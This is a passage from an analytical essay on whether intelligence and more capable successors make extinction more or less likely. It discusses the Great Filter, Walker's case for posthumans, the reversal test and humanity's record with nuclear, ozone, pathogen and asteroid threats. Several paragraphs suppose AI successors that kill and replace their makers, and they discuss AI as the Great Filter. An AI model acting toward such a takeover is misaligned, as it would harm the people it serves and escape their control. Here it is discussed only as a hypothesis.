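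Birds provide the clearest evidence that the type of threat matters. Ducatez and three colleagues (2020) measured flexibility by behaviour instead of brain size, using more than 3,800 reports of wild birds feeding in new ways. Cormorants in New Zealand, for example, timed their fishing to the ferries, whose propellers confused the fish. Across 8,641 species, those with at least one recorded innovation were at lower risk of extinction, and their populations were more likely to be stable or growing. The researchers allowed for ornithologists watching some species more closely than others. Innovation lowered the danger from habitat destruction, because a bird that can find new food copes better when its old food disappears, but it did not reduce the danger from invasive species or from overexploitation by people.

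Differences in threat may also explain why two findings about primates seem to conflict. *Slowly but Surely* reports that young primates survive better in species with larger brains, and that the effect is about twice as strong as that of body size. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues nevertheless found that larger-brained primates are more endangered. A large brain could well protect a young monkey from predators and hunger but not from people with guns and chainsaws. If the same applies to humans facing much more capable successors, our intelligence may not protect us.

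Brain size is also a loose measure of intelligence. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* describes tests on 203 birds of 15 species. Species with larger brains were better at getting food out of puzzles, but brain size was unrelated to self-control or how well the birds learned cues. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between brain size and innovation among 144 bird species that people had introduced to new regions. Some of the studies that seem to contradict one another may be measuring different abilities.

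None of this research tests the claim that intelligence creates its own dangers. The animals died of hunger, predators, climate, lost habitat or human hunting, and no species in any of the samples had made a weapon that could wipe it out. The closest parallel is an innovating bird risking its own life. Ducatez and colleagues thought that new techniques might have greater downsides for a bird than new foods, for example by exposing it to new predators, but the two types of innovation had similar benefits. A fatal experiment of this kind would kill a few birds without threatening the species.

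The studies do support one part of the argument from management, since flexible behaviour seems to help animals survive some changes they did not cause. For humans that benefit is small, because the age of our species shows that our natural risk of extinction was already very low. The question about successors concerns risks from technology, and to learn about those from other species we would need to observe one that has technology.

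### The Great Filter

The galaxy contains billions of planets that might support life, and many of them are much older than the Earth. Civilisations on some of them could have spread from star to star millions of years ago, yet astronomers see no sign of any. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everybody was.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Great Filter* (1998) that something must stop nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. A planet has to pass through a series of steps, including the origin of life, complex cells, animals with large brains and technology like ours, and at least one of them must be extremely unlikely. Hanson called the whole obstacle the Great Filter. We have been lucky if the hard steps are all behind us, but if one is still ahead, almost every civilisation that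 reaches our stage fails to go further. Klotz suggests that the filter is ahead of us and is general intelligence itself, because of the threats it creates, though he calls this speculative.

The silence of the sky limits only the product of two chances, the chance that a planet produces a civilisation at our stage and the chance that such a civilisation goes on to spread among the stars. Suppose the galaxy has a billion suitable planets, and that we would have noticed even one civilisation that had spread. The chance that a planet goes all the way from dead matter to a spreading civilisation is then probably no more than about one in a billion. If one planet in a thousand reaches our stage, a million civilisations have done so and at most about one went on to spread, which would be terrible news. If only one planet in a billion reaches our stage, we are probably alone, and the sky would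 be silent even if every civilisation at our stage went on to thrive.

For self-destruction to explain why we see no other civilisations, it would also have to eliminate nearly all of them. If 1,000 civilisations had reached our stage and each had a 90% chance of destroying itself, we should expect about 100 to survive, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 10⁴⁶. For an even chance of no survivors, each would need a more than 99.9% chance of destroying itself. Wars between rival states could not plausibly destroy civilisations that consistently, because some would presumably have a single government or be unusually cautious. Only a danger that follows from intelligence itself would be universal enough, and Klotz claims to have found one.

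### Successors should be visible too

A civilisation's AI systems might kill and replace their makers, as in the case of the billion-year machine civilisation, and then use the energy of other stars. From far away, this would look the same as a civilisation that had survived. Such AI systems could not be the Great Filter, because something would still be spreading through space.

We have seen no other civilisations, which is evidence against successors commonly destroying their makers and then prospering. If ten civilisations in our galaxy had been destroyed by their successors, and each group of successors had an even chance of spreading visibly, the probability of seeing none of them would be about 1 in 1,000. Self-destruction through AI can explain why we see no other civilisations only if the successors also die out or remain undetected.

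If successors elsewhere die out, that supports the argument from the record, since even beings more capable than their makers would have failed to manage the dangers they faced. The argument gets no support if they survive but stay quiet. They might have no wish to expand, or might live for billions of years around one star using little energy. Their yearly risk could be tiny, and we would never know. But quietness, like extinction, has to be almost universal to explain the silence, because a single group that chose to spread would break it.

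The objection weakens if expansion is very fast. We would see a civilisation spreading at nearly the speed of light only shortly before it arrived, because its light would travel only slightly faster than it did. It might also take over planets where new observers would otherwise have evolved, so anyone looking at the sky probably lives in a region nobody has reached. The same kind of selection effect complicates estimates of natural risk. It matters less within our own galaxy, which such a civilisation could cross in a few hundred thousand years, a short time compared with the age of most stars.

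The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed AI as the Great Filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the Great Filter That Makes Advanced Technical Civilisations Rare in the Universe?* (2024). He argues that AI develops much faster than the ability to live on several planets, so a civilisation reaches superintelligence while a single disaster can still end it. He suggests that technical civilisations typically last less than 200 years.

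Garrett uses the Drake equation to connect this lifetime to the silence. The equation estimates N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals we could detect. In its simplest form, N = R × L, where R is the number of such civilisations that arise each year and L is the number of years each one sends out signals. If one arose every ten years and sent out signals for 200 years, only about 20 would be active at any time among more than 100 billion stars, and astronomers could easily have missed them.

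The calculation shows that short lifetimes are compatible with the silence, but it is weak evidence for them, because a low R fits the silence equally well. L must also include the successors' signals. If superintelligent systems went on transmitting or building after their makers had died, L would be long even if the makers' lifetimes were short, so Garrett's explanation also requires the machines to fall silent within about two centuries.

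### Whether the silence needs explaining

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had already questioned the puzzle itself in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They objected that people usually use a single best guess for each term of the Drake equation, which hides how uncertain some of them are.

In their example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each takes its average value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. An empty galaxy then seems practically impossible. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in about 21% of draws. A few low factors are enough to make the product tiny, while the average of 100 comes largely from a minority of draws with very many civilisations.

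The real uncertainties are much wider, above all for the origin of life, where plausible estimates differ by many powers of ten. The three researchers used distributions that reflect this and took the silence into account. They put the chance that we are alone in our galaxy between 53% and 99.6%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe between 39% and 85%. If we may well be alone, we don't need to suppose that civilisations destroy themselves to explain the silence.

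The silence could still be some evidence of danger ahead. Let d be our initial probability that civilisations at our stage never spread, successors included, and r our initial probability that nobody else has reached this stage. Suppose also that if others had reached it and could spread, we would have seen them. After observing silence, the probability that civilisations never spread becomes

d ÷ (d + (1 − d) × r)

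If d is 10% and r is 90%, the silence raises d only to about 11%. If r is 50%, d rises to about 18%, and if r is 1%, to about 92%. How much the silence should worry us therefore depends mostly on how likely we thought it was, before taking the silence into account, that we are alone.

Some philosophers would lower r, arguing that a universe with many civilisations was more likely to contain us. By the same disputed reasoning, our existence is evidence of a safe past, but here it makes the future look worse. Finding life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth could also lower r. The origin of life could then hardly be the step that stops most planets, and more of the filter might lie ahead of us.

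## The argument that greater capability manages risk better

The human record and the lack of any detected alien civilisation leave open the possibility that our successors would be safer than we are. The philosopher Mark Walker argued in his 2009 essay "Ship of Fools" that creating posthumans is the best way to keep civilisation from destroying itself. First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?* quotes his thesis. Walker grants that making posthumans "may be a very dangerous social experiment", but he thinks refusing to try is more dangerous, because advancing technology makes it very likely that a future with only humans will end in extinction.

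### Walker's three courses

According to a critical post in The New Atlantis, Walker believes that more people are becoming able to do greater harm, particularly through biotechnology. On this view, humanity can carry on as it is, give up the dangerous knowledge and tools, or create posthumans.

Verdoux, who follows Walker closely here, describes carrying on as the policy of remaking the world but not human beings. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama defends it by arguing that equal rights depend on an essence that all humans share. Walker objects that this policy does nothing to solve the dual-use problem, because biologists working for peaceful ends would still produce knowledge that someone else could use to end civilisation.

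Walker thinks that giving up genetic engineering is hopeless, because governments would have to destroy the existing tools and knowledge as well as stop new research. He compares this to the American prohibition of alcohol, which failed partly because the knowledge and simple equipment for brewing were everywhere. The effort would also have to be global, and countries with advanced genetics would not give up the technology without good assurance that every other country was doing the same. Verdoux adds that a ban would drive research underground, and that amateurs working in secret are more dangerous than professionals in controlled laboratories.

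That last point compares the risk from each person, but the total risk is what matters. Suppose an amateur is ten times as likely as a professional to cause a disaster, and a ban replaces every hundred professionals with one secret amateur. The risk from this research would then fall by 90%. A ban could still fail for Walker's other reasons, but the danger from each person who evades it does not show that it would increase the total risk.

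Walker's list of three courses is also incomplete. Verdoux points out that most modern opponents of technology want to give up some technologies and develop others, and that the computer scientist Bill Joy asked for moratoria on particular fields such as nanotechnology. A government could restrict the synthesis of a few dangerous viruses without destroying all the tools of genetics. It could do so whether or not it also allowed enhancement, so the three courses are not mutually exclusive. Ruling out two of them supports the third only if there are no intermediate options.

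### The ceiling on harm

One of Walker's two reasons for preferring posthumans is that they "probably won't have much more capacity for evil than we have", or than we will have soon. He thinks humans have almost reached the limit of the harm they can do. A species that can already destroy its civilisation has little room to become more dangerous, so making its successors more powerful should add little risk.

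This confuses how bad a disaster could be with how likely it is. Extinction may be the worst that a weapon can do to a species, but its probability can keep rising long after it becomes possible. If the yearly risk of extinction rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of surviving a century drops from about 90% to about 37%.

Walker's fear about carrying on depends on this distinction. Humanity reaches the limit of its capacity for evil once a single person can release a virus that kills everyone. A thousand such people would not raise that limit, but they would make a release far more likely, which is why Walker thinks the spread of biotechnology is so dangerous. Posthumans who found a way to make such a virus in an afternoon would also increase the danger without increasing the capacity for evil in his sense.

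Technology may also lead to outcomes worse than extinction. The New Atlantis suggests that neuroscience could open new ways to cause pain and degradation, and doubts that the destruction of civilisation is the worst that could happen. Many people would consider a future of endless torment worse than no future at all.

Walker's point is stronger as a claim about probability, which does have a ceiling. If humans left as they are have a 90% chance of extinction, creating posthumans can add at most 10 percentage points and might remove up to 90. With Ord's estimate of about 17% for the next century, it could add up to 83 points and remove at most 17. Walker's case for the experiment therefore depends on his pessimism about a future without it.

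### Virtue by definition

Walker's other reason is that posthumans would be "smarter and more virtuous than we are", and so the best candidates to lead civilisation through a dangerous time. The New Atlantis argues that this is close to a tautology, because it amounts to saying that virtuous beings will do virtuous things if the project works as advertised, and we learn nothing about risk from that.

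The charge of circularity is a little unfair, because Walker's argument depends on an assumption that could be false. In the passage that First Things quotes, he describes intelligence, happiness, long life and virtue as likely targets for enhancement, and he assumes that each has deep roots in human biology. His argument works only if enhancement succeeds, and he needs to show that success is likely enough.

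Let p be the chance that the attempt produces beings who are virtuous as well as clever. The chance that civilisation survives is then

p × G + (1 − p) × B

where G is the chance of survival if the attempt succeeds and B the chance if it yields clever beings without the virtue. Suppose that carrying on gives a 50% chance of survival, that G is 90% and that B is 30%. Creating posthumans is then the better bet if p is more than one in three. If clever beings without virtue had only a 10% chance of survival, p would have to exceed one half. Someone who shares all of Walker's fears about a future with only humans could still reject his proposal by doubting that engineers can produce virtue on demand.

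Walker's posthumans may also be safe mainly because they are virtuous. IAI's *Mark Alan Walker*, a short profile, describes him as arguing that humans have a responsibility to perfect themselves in morality and virtue. If virtue is the main reason his posthumans are safe, his essay supports making kinder beings but gives no reason to make more intelligent ones. It supports the argument that greater capability manages risk better only if intelligence tends to bring virtue, or if intelligence protects a civilisation even without it.

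A commenter on the New Atlantis post asked why the wisest and best people do not run the world today, and why they would be more likely to if engineers had made them. The commenter also complained that Walker never explains how posthumans would stop a malicious amateur from releasing a virus. Unless everyone became posthuman at once, posthumans would share the world with such people for a long time. Posthumans might help by detecting outbreaks sooner or designing vaccines faster, which would require capability but no political power.

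Even if more capable successors prevented a catastrophe, they might not save humans. The New Atlantis argues that posthumans would probably replace human civilisation instead of leading it, and that we might understand their kindness no better than a cat understands why its owner limits its food. First Things objects more bluntly that, on this view, the only way to save humanity is apparently to get rid of it ourselves. Walker's argument is strongest when the concern is the survival of civilisation, whoever its members are.

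### The safest course that still raises the risk

Verdoux accepts the argument from the record but still reaches Walker's conclusion, arguing that every alternative to creating posthumans is even more dangerous. One alternative is the return to hunting and gathering that anarcho-primitivists want, which would cause suffering on an enormous scale because far more people are alive than wild food could support.

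The two arguments are consistent because they make different comparisons. The argument from the record compares successors with humans today. Verdoux compares them with future humans, who would have much the same dangerous technology as the successors but would be no better at handling it than we are. Suppose the yearly risk of self-destruction is 1 in 1,000 today, and that with the technology of 2100 it would be 1 in 100 for unenhanced humans and 1 in 200 for enhanced ones. Successors would then face five times our yearly risk, but half the risk of the people who would otherwise have lived in their place. For anyone deciding whether to create successors, the comparison with those future humans matters more.

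It is also much harder to make, because it needs two forecasts instead of one. In the shorter version of the argument, Torres favours enhancement "by a process of elimination", on the grounds that relinquishing a whole field of technology or banning the modification of humans seems entirely implausible. But a worldwide ban may be very safe if adopted, even if it has no chance of adoption. Verdoux's conclusion depends instead on the claim that the partial bans governments might actually adopt would leave people in more danger than enhancement would.

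### Dangers that people cannot grasp

The physicist David Deutsch defends a more general optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people with the right knowledge can do anything the laws of nature allow, and that every evil comes from a lack of knowledge. On this view, past civilisations fell because they did not know how to deal with whatever destroyed them.

This is true in a sense, but it favours neither argument. A civilisation that dies in a nuclear war lacked some knowledge, perhaps of how to keep the peace. It would also have avoided that war if it had not known how to split the atom. If Deutsch is right, a solution exists for every danger that physics allows us to escape, but a civilisation has to find the solution before the danger kills it.

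Some writers suspect that humans cannot understand some existential threats, a view called risk mysterianism. Philosophers say that a mind is cognitively closed to a problem if it cannot grasp the answer however long it studies, as a dog cannot grasp algebra. The philosopher Colin McGinn believes that humans are cognitively closed to the relation between mind and body, and he and others who share this view are called "mysterians". Slate's *The Case for Radically Enhancing Humanity* describes a hypothetical danger that we could recognise only by understanding a theory that depends on a concept no human brain can form. We would not know that we needed a defence, but enhanced minds might see the danger.

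A danger could be beyond our understanding because of its type, as in that example, or its size. Nobody can keep track of every interaction in an ecosystem or a world economy, although each one may be simple. Computers and teams of specialists can help with size, and successors would extend that help, but only a different kind of mind could help with dangers of a type we can't understand.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, dispute McGinn's case that such absolute limits exist. They argue that people may be able to represent an answer that they cannot picture or accept intuitively. Physicists, for example, calculate in spaces of many dimensions that none of them can visualise. If present humans can represent almost any danger with enough mathematics and time, the advantage of more capable minds would be mostly speed.

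An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies combines cognitive closure with the selection effect that complicates estimates of natural risk, and warns that our situation may be far more precarious than we can tell. This is probably too gloomy about natural dangers, because the bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the age of our species also covers hazards we could never understand.

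That leaves dangers we might create without being able to understand them. More capable beings would recognise some of these, but they would also build things that we could not, including some they might be unable to understand themselves. Risk mysterianism is a good reason to expect successors to see more dangers than we do. To show that successors would also be safer, its defenders would have to argue that understanding grows faster than the things that need to be understood.

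### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test in 2006 to expose status quo bias, a preference for things as they are merely because they are that way. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise a quantity such as human intelligence. The test is to ask whether they think lowering it would also be bad. If they do, they are claiming that the present level is better than those on either side, and they should explain why we happen to be at such a favourable point. If they can't, we should suspect bias.

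Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), the use of technology to make people smarter, applied this test to existential risk in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, written as tsvibt in November 2025. He argues that making many people less smart would not lower the risk, and he finds it implausible that the present level of intelligence is the best one for avoiding catastrophe. He concludes that more intelligence would probably lower the risk. He is concerned particularly with the risk from artificial general intelligence, and he says the argument is not a proof.

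His first answer is reasonable, but the reason for it weakens the test. If everyone became less intelligent tomorrow, the nuclear warheads would still exist, and less able people would be guarding them. Raising intelligence could add new weapons. Both changes could therefore increase the risk, and we would not need a coincidence to explain why. The same would be true at almost any level of intelligence that a technological species had reached.

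The test also doesn't show whether a large increase in intelligence would lower risk, even if a small one would. Suppose that the yearly risk is 1 in 500 for people ten IQ points below us, 1 in 1,000 at our level, 1 in 2,000 at ten points above and 1 in 50 at a hundred points above. Both of Benson-Tilsen's answers would be correct, and a ten-point gain would halve the risk, but successors a hundred points above us would face twenty times our risk.

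Comparing the risk at different levels of capability is even less useful for judging the risk of moving between them. Beings far above us might be almost perfectly safe, but civilisation might first have to spend fifty years at intermediate levels with a 1 in 50 risk of existential catastrophe each year. Only about 36% of civilisations would survive that period. The transition could then be a bad bet for people now alive, even if the end state were safer than the present.

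Bostrom and Ord recognised that the difficulties of change can justify keeping things as they are, and designed a double reversal test to account for this. Suppose a chemical entering the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors prevent the loss of intelligence with a permanent genetic treatment that raises it by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, and people will become smarter than before unless someone pollutes the water again. Hardly anyone would favour polluting it. If the same people oppose enhancement, they cannot be objecting to high intelligence itself.

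The reversal test is a good test of bias but not of safety. We refuse to poison people to make them less intelligent because intelligence is good for them and poisoning is wrong, and neither reason depends on what weapons a smarter population would invent. At most, the test shifts the burden of argument, and the argument from the record can meet that burden because it includes a mechanism.

### Why good outcomes may need more ideas

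Benson-Tilsen's more substantial argument is that very good outcomes take more ideas than very bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deeply and what to do afterwards. It is much easier to pile up nuclear material that melts down than to build a reactor that supplies usable energy without melting down. Most changes to a complicated system make it worse, so improving it takes more understanding than wrecking it.

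Benson-Tilsen adds that good outcomes often allow only one attempt. People trying to build a powerful AI system can learn from many failures, because those failures do not kill them. Anyone trying to make the first superhuman system safe may have no chance to correct a mistake. When trial and error would be fatal, people have to rely on theory and foresight, which depend more on intelligence. He concludes that more intelligence would increase our power to bring about good outcomes more than our power to bring about bad ones.

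The asymmetry is plausible, but its implications depend on where we start. If people can already cause a certain disaster and don't know how to prevent it, making them smarter adds little danger and a good deal of protection. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is our position with AI, since nobody knows how to align a superhuman system. But if nobody alive can cause a certain disaster, and preventing it is harder than causing it, then a gradual rise in intelligence will make the disaster possible before it makes it preventable. Defenders of the argument from the record could accept Benson-Tilsen's premise as it stands.

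He also gives reasons to think that smarter people would be less inclined to build dangerous AI. If millions of geniuses were curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on machines that might do the same. Researchers who could foresee the consequences clearly would realize that their work might kill them. And if amplification were available to everyone, it would strengthen the majority who want to restrain reckless research as well as the few who want to do it. These are guesses about motives, and the last holds only if the technology spreads beyond a minority.

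Benson-Tilsen accepts the objection that many of the newly intelligent would work on making AI more powerful. He replies that a society which turns its brightest people towards dangerous work has a serious problem, and that solving it will take more brainpower. That may be right in the long run, but until the problem is solved, the extra brainpower would be drawn into the same dangerous work.

### Two thresholds

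The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu fear the opposite effect. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* summarises their worry that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so help clever, malicious people make new weapons of mass destruction. They and Benson-Tilsen could agree that causing a catastrophe takes less intelligence than preventing one, but they differ over what happens when everyone becomes smarter.

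Suppose a million people have IQ scores on the usual bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Building a certain weapon takes a score of 130, and devising a defence against it takes 145. Everyone then gains 15 points.

| Group | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to build the weapon (130 or more) | 22,750 | 158,655 | 7 times |
| Able to devise a defence (145 or more) | 1,350 | 22,750 | 17 times |

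Both groups grow, but the defenders grow faster, because shifting a bell curve has a proportionally larger effect on the rarest scores. At first there are 17 potential attackers for every defender, and afterwards there are seven. This seems to favour the argument from management. But there are about 136,000 more people who could build the weapon, and the risk depends on how well the additional defenders offset them.

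Let the risk be proportional to the number of potential attackers, and suppose that defenders divide it by their own number raised to a power a. The rise in intelligence then multiplies the risk by

7 ÷ 17ᵃ

If a is 1, so that doubling the number of defenders halves the risk, the risk falls to about 40% of its old level. If a is one half, because defenders often duplicate one another's work, the risk rises by about 70%. The break-even point is a cut of about 38% for each doubling of defenders. Nobody knows the real figure, which surely differs between threats. One team's vaccine can protect everybody, whereas a thousand excellent engineers may be unable to stop a missile.

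A larger gain helps the defenders only a little more. According to the Slate essay, Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos, breeding from it and repeating the process ten times could add up to 130 IQ points. With that gain, almost everyone could both build the weapon and devise the defence. The number of attackers would grow 44 times and the number of defenders about 740 times. Each doubling of defenders would still have to cut the risk by about a third.

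The example also assumes that no new weapons are discovered. If the smarter population discovered a second weapon that took a score of 145 to build and 160 to counter, 22,750 people could build it and 1,350 could stop it, the same numbers as for the first weapon before anyone became smarter. Even if the danger from the first weapon had shrunk, the second would add a danger as large as the original one.

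Intelligence could still reduce the chance that any given person who can build a weapon causes a disaster. Slate distinguishes disasters caused by error from those caused by malice. People with higher IQs tend to be healthier and less likely to die early, and one explanation is that they make fewer of the mistakes that lead to illness and accidents. A smarter population might therefore be less likely to destroy itself by accident. But this evidence is a weak guide to handling a technology that nobody has used before, because it comes from people avoiding familiar dangers, mostly with advice and equipment that others had already worked out.

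The essay argues that enhancement could both reduce and increase the risk from malice. It might correct some of the false beliefs behind fanaticism, but it would not have stopped Ted Kaczynski, the Harvard-educated mathematician who killed people with letter bombs. It could also help would-be killers find ways to kill more people, and give many people access to a doomsday weapon sooner.

### Klotz's objections

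Klotz fully accepts the achievements of intelligence, including the eradication of smallpox and a global life expectancy of over 70 years, but gives three reasons for doubting that they show intelligence is good for long-term survival.

He first argues that the evidence covers advantages within one species over decades and centuries, while the survival of a lineage takes millions of years to judge. That is a good reply to anyone who takes human dominance as proof that intelligence lasts. The argument from management doesn't need so long a record, however, because it can appeal to mechanisms that we can check now. For example, engineers can calculate whether a spacecraft would push an asteroid off course. This kind of calculation can't show whether a civilisation would refrain from using its rockets on itself.

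Klotz also suspects bias, because intelligent beings naturally measure success by technology and control over the environment, which intelligence produces. But valuing the prevention of extinction does not reflect this bias. Klotz recommends persistence as a neutral measure, and defenders of the management argument claim that intelligent beings can do well on that measure.

His remaining reason is that advantages can turn into handicaps. Sabre-toothed cats had teeth well suited to killing large prey, but the teeth became a liability when that prey declined. The enormous antlers of the Irish elk helped males compete for mates but may have required too many resources to grow once conditions changed. Intelligence might likewise become a handicap once a species discovers nuclear physics.

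The comparison overlooks that an intelligent species can see its own abilities becoming a danger, which gives it at least some chance of changing course. People can decide to build fewer warheads, whereas an elk cannot decide to grow smaller antlers. Successors with more foresight should see the danger earlier. This does not refute Klotz, because a species can see the danger and be capable of disarming, yet still not do so.

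Klotz also thinks that anyone who appeals to an intelligence advanced enough to stop an asteroid concedes his main claim, since no such intelligence has ever saved a species. He is right that none has, but this is very weak evidence that beings able to try would fail.

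## How well people have managed the threats they made

Klotz's most important reply to the objection that intelligence can prevent extinction is that humans have so far created existential risks faster than ways to mitigate them, a mismatch he says "may prove fatal". He gives dates for when the threats were created but not for the efforts to reduce them.

For Klotz's argument to hold, "faster" must mean that new dangers arrive before people have dealt with the old ones, so that the number of unsolved threats keeps growing. Almost every hazard appears before its remedy, and this matters little if the gap is short or the danger in the meantime is small. The table gives dates for three self-made threats and for two natural ones that only a technological species can reduce. An effective response means the first measure that clearly reduced the danger.

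| Threat | Created | Recognised | Effective response | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 | 1987, in part | about 12,000 warheads in nine countries |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1928 | 1974 | 1987 | an Antarctic ozone hole that should close in the 2060s |
| Engineered pathogens | 1973 | 1974 | rules for laboratories from 1975, none for the whole threat | a weapons treaty without inspectors, and skills that keep spreading |
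| Smallpox | natural | ancient | vaccine in 1796, last natural case in 1977 | two official stocks of the virus |
| Asteroid impact | natural | 1980 | surveys from 1998 | smaller asteroids and comets that nobody has found |

On these dates, the number of unsolved self-made threats has grown since 1945, as Klotz says. But his list of five such threats leaves out the ozone layer, the one that people have come closest to solving. Lists of present dangers tend to omit those that earlier generations removed, which makes people's record of managing threats look worse than it is.

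### Nuclear weapons

People recognised the nuclear danger before they had created it. In June 1945, a month before the first test, a committee of scientists in the American bomb project warned of an arms race. They did not know that smoke from burning cities might darken and cool the whole planet, the effect that makes nuclear war a plausible cause of extinction. Kennedy could not have known how bad a war might be when he judged its odds in 1962. Researchers worked out the effect only in 1982 and 1983, when the world's stockpile was close to its peak.

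Neither side in the Cuban missile crisis knew how close it was to nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine without realising that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts differ over what happened on board, but in the best-known version the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Meanwhile, American officers were planning an invasion of Cuba, unaware that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons.

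The two governments did learn from the crisis. In 1963 they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But they kept building them, and the world's stockpile more than doubled over the next quarter of a century. It peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and had fallen by more than 80%, to 12,187, by the start of 2026 (L'Orient Today, 2026). The fall began around the time of the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, and sped up when the Cold War ended.

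The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. It estimates that about 9,745 warheads are in military stockpiles for potential use, of which 4,012 are deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert. L'Orient Today reports that the number of weapons deployed and ready to use rose significantly in 2025.

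The treaties have weakened too. The 1987 missile treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START, which capped the long-range warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, in force since 1970, has done better. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and there are nine today. According to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), whose count runs to the start of 2026, no country apart from the United States and Russia currently sees a need for more than a few hundred warheads, although many of the other nuclear-armed countries are adding to theirs.

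The risk of extinction from nuclear weapons is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that the war kills everyone. Smaller arsenals make it less likely that a war would kill everyone. The direct line between Washington and Moscow made war less likely, but rivalry, accidents and faulty warning systems can make it more likely again, whatever the size of the arsenals. SIPRI notes growing uncertainty about how far states are building AI into the systems that command their nuclear forces. More than forty years after people recognised this threat, they have managed it in part, and they could lose some of that progress.

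### Chemicals that destroy ozone

The American chemist Thomas Midgley, who had earlier put lead into petrol, helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. They seemed safer than the refrigerator coolants they replaced, which could poison people or catch fire. Nobody saw the danger until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would drift up into the stratosphere. Sunlight there would split off their chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life on the surface from ultraviolet light.

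In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far deeper than any model had predicted. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs, and they soon replaced the cut with a ban. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol. Chlorine in the stratosphere has been falling for decades, and scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

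This is the best case for the argument from management. The response came 13 years after the warning, and its effect is measurable. But the warning came in time partly by luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that manufacturers could have built the industry on bromine compounds. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone dozens of times more effectively than chlorine. If they had used bromine, he thought, the world might have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before chemists understood the cause.

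Nobody has shown that such a loss of ozone would have ended humanity. It would have damaged crops, sea life and people's skin and eyes on a vast scale, but some people might well have survived. The ozone case is good evidence that people can manage a danger to the whole planet, but weaker evidence that they can manage a danger of extinction.

### Engineered pathogens

Biologists reacted to the danger of their own techniques faster than physicists or chemists had. Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and their colleagues first transferred genes between organisms in 1973. A year later Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked biologists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules.

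The rules dealt with accidents caused by well-meaning scientists. Governments had already tried to deal with malice through the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. The convention still has no inspectors, because talks on adding them failed in 2001.

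Meanwhile, the necessary skills have spread. In 2002 American researchers built a working poliovirus from DNA they had ordered by mail, and a Canadian team later did the same with horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Many companies that make DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, but they do so mostly by choice, and a customer can look for a company that doesn't.

Protection has also improved. Researchers published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine less than eleven months later, in December. The previous record for developing a vaccine, against mumps, was about four years. Scientific skill made this much faster, but the virus had already spread around the world by the spring of 2020.

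### Smallpox and asteroids

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, although Edward Jenner had tested his vaccine in 1796. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, 181 years after that test. The delay was partly technical, because early vaccines spoiled in the heat. Eradication became practical only with a freeze-dried vaccine, a cheap forked needle and the method of tracing and vaccinating everyone near each new patient. It also required organisation and agreement between countries. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, and the United States became one of its main backers while both countries were adding to their nuclear arsenals.

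The eradication of smallpox led countries to stop routine vaccination, so most people now alive have no immunity. In 1978 the virus killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold official stocks, and the horsepox experiment suggests that a skilled team could rebuild the virus without them. Any future outbreak would almost certainly result from human actions.

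Asteroids have been a danger for as long as there has been life, but scientists first made a strong case in 1980 that one had caused a mass extinction. NASA began a systematic search for the largest nearby asteroids in 1998, and astronomers have now found nearly all of those more than a kilometre across. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by 33 minutes. An asteroid a kilometre wide would have about 240 times the volume of Dimorphos, so deflecting it would take a much bigger push or many more years of warning.

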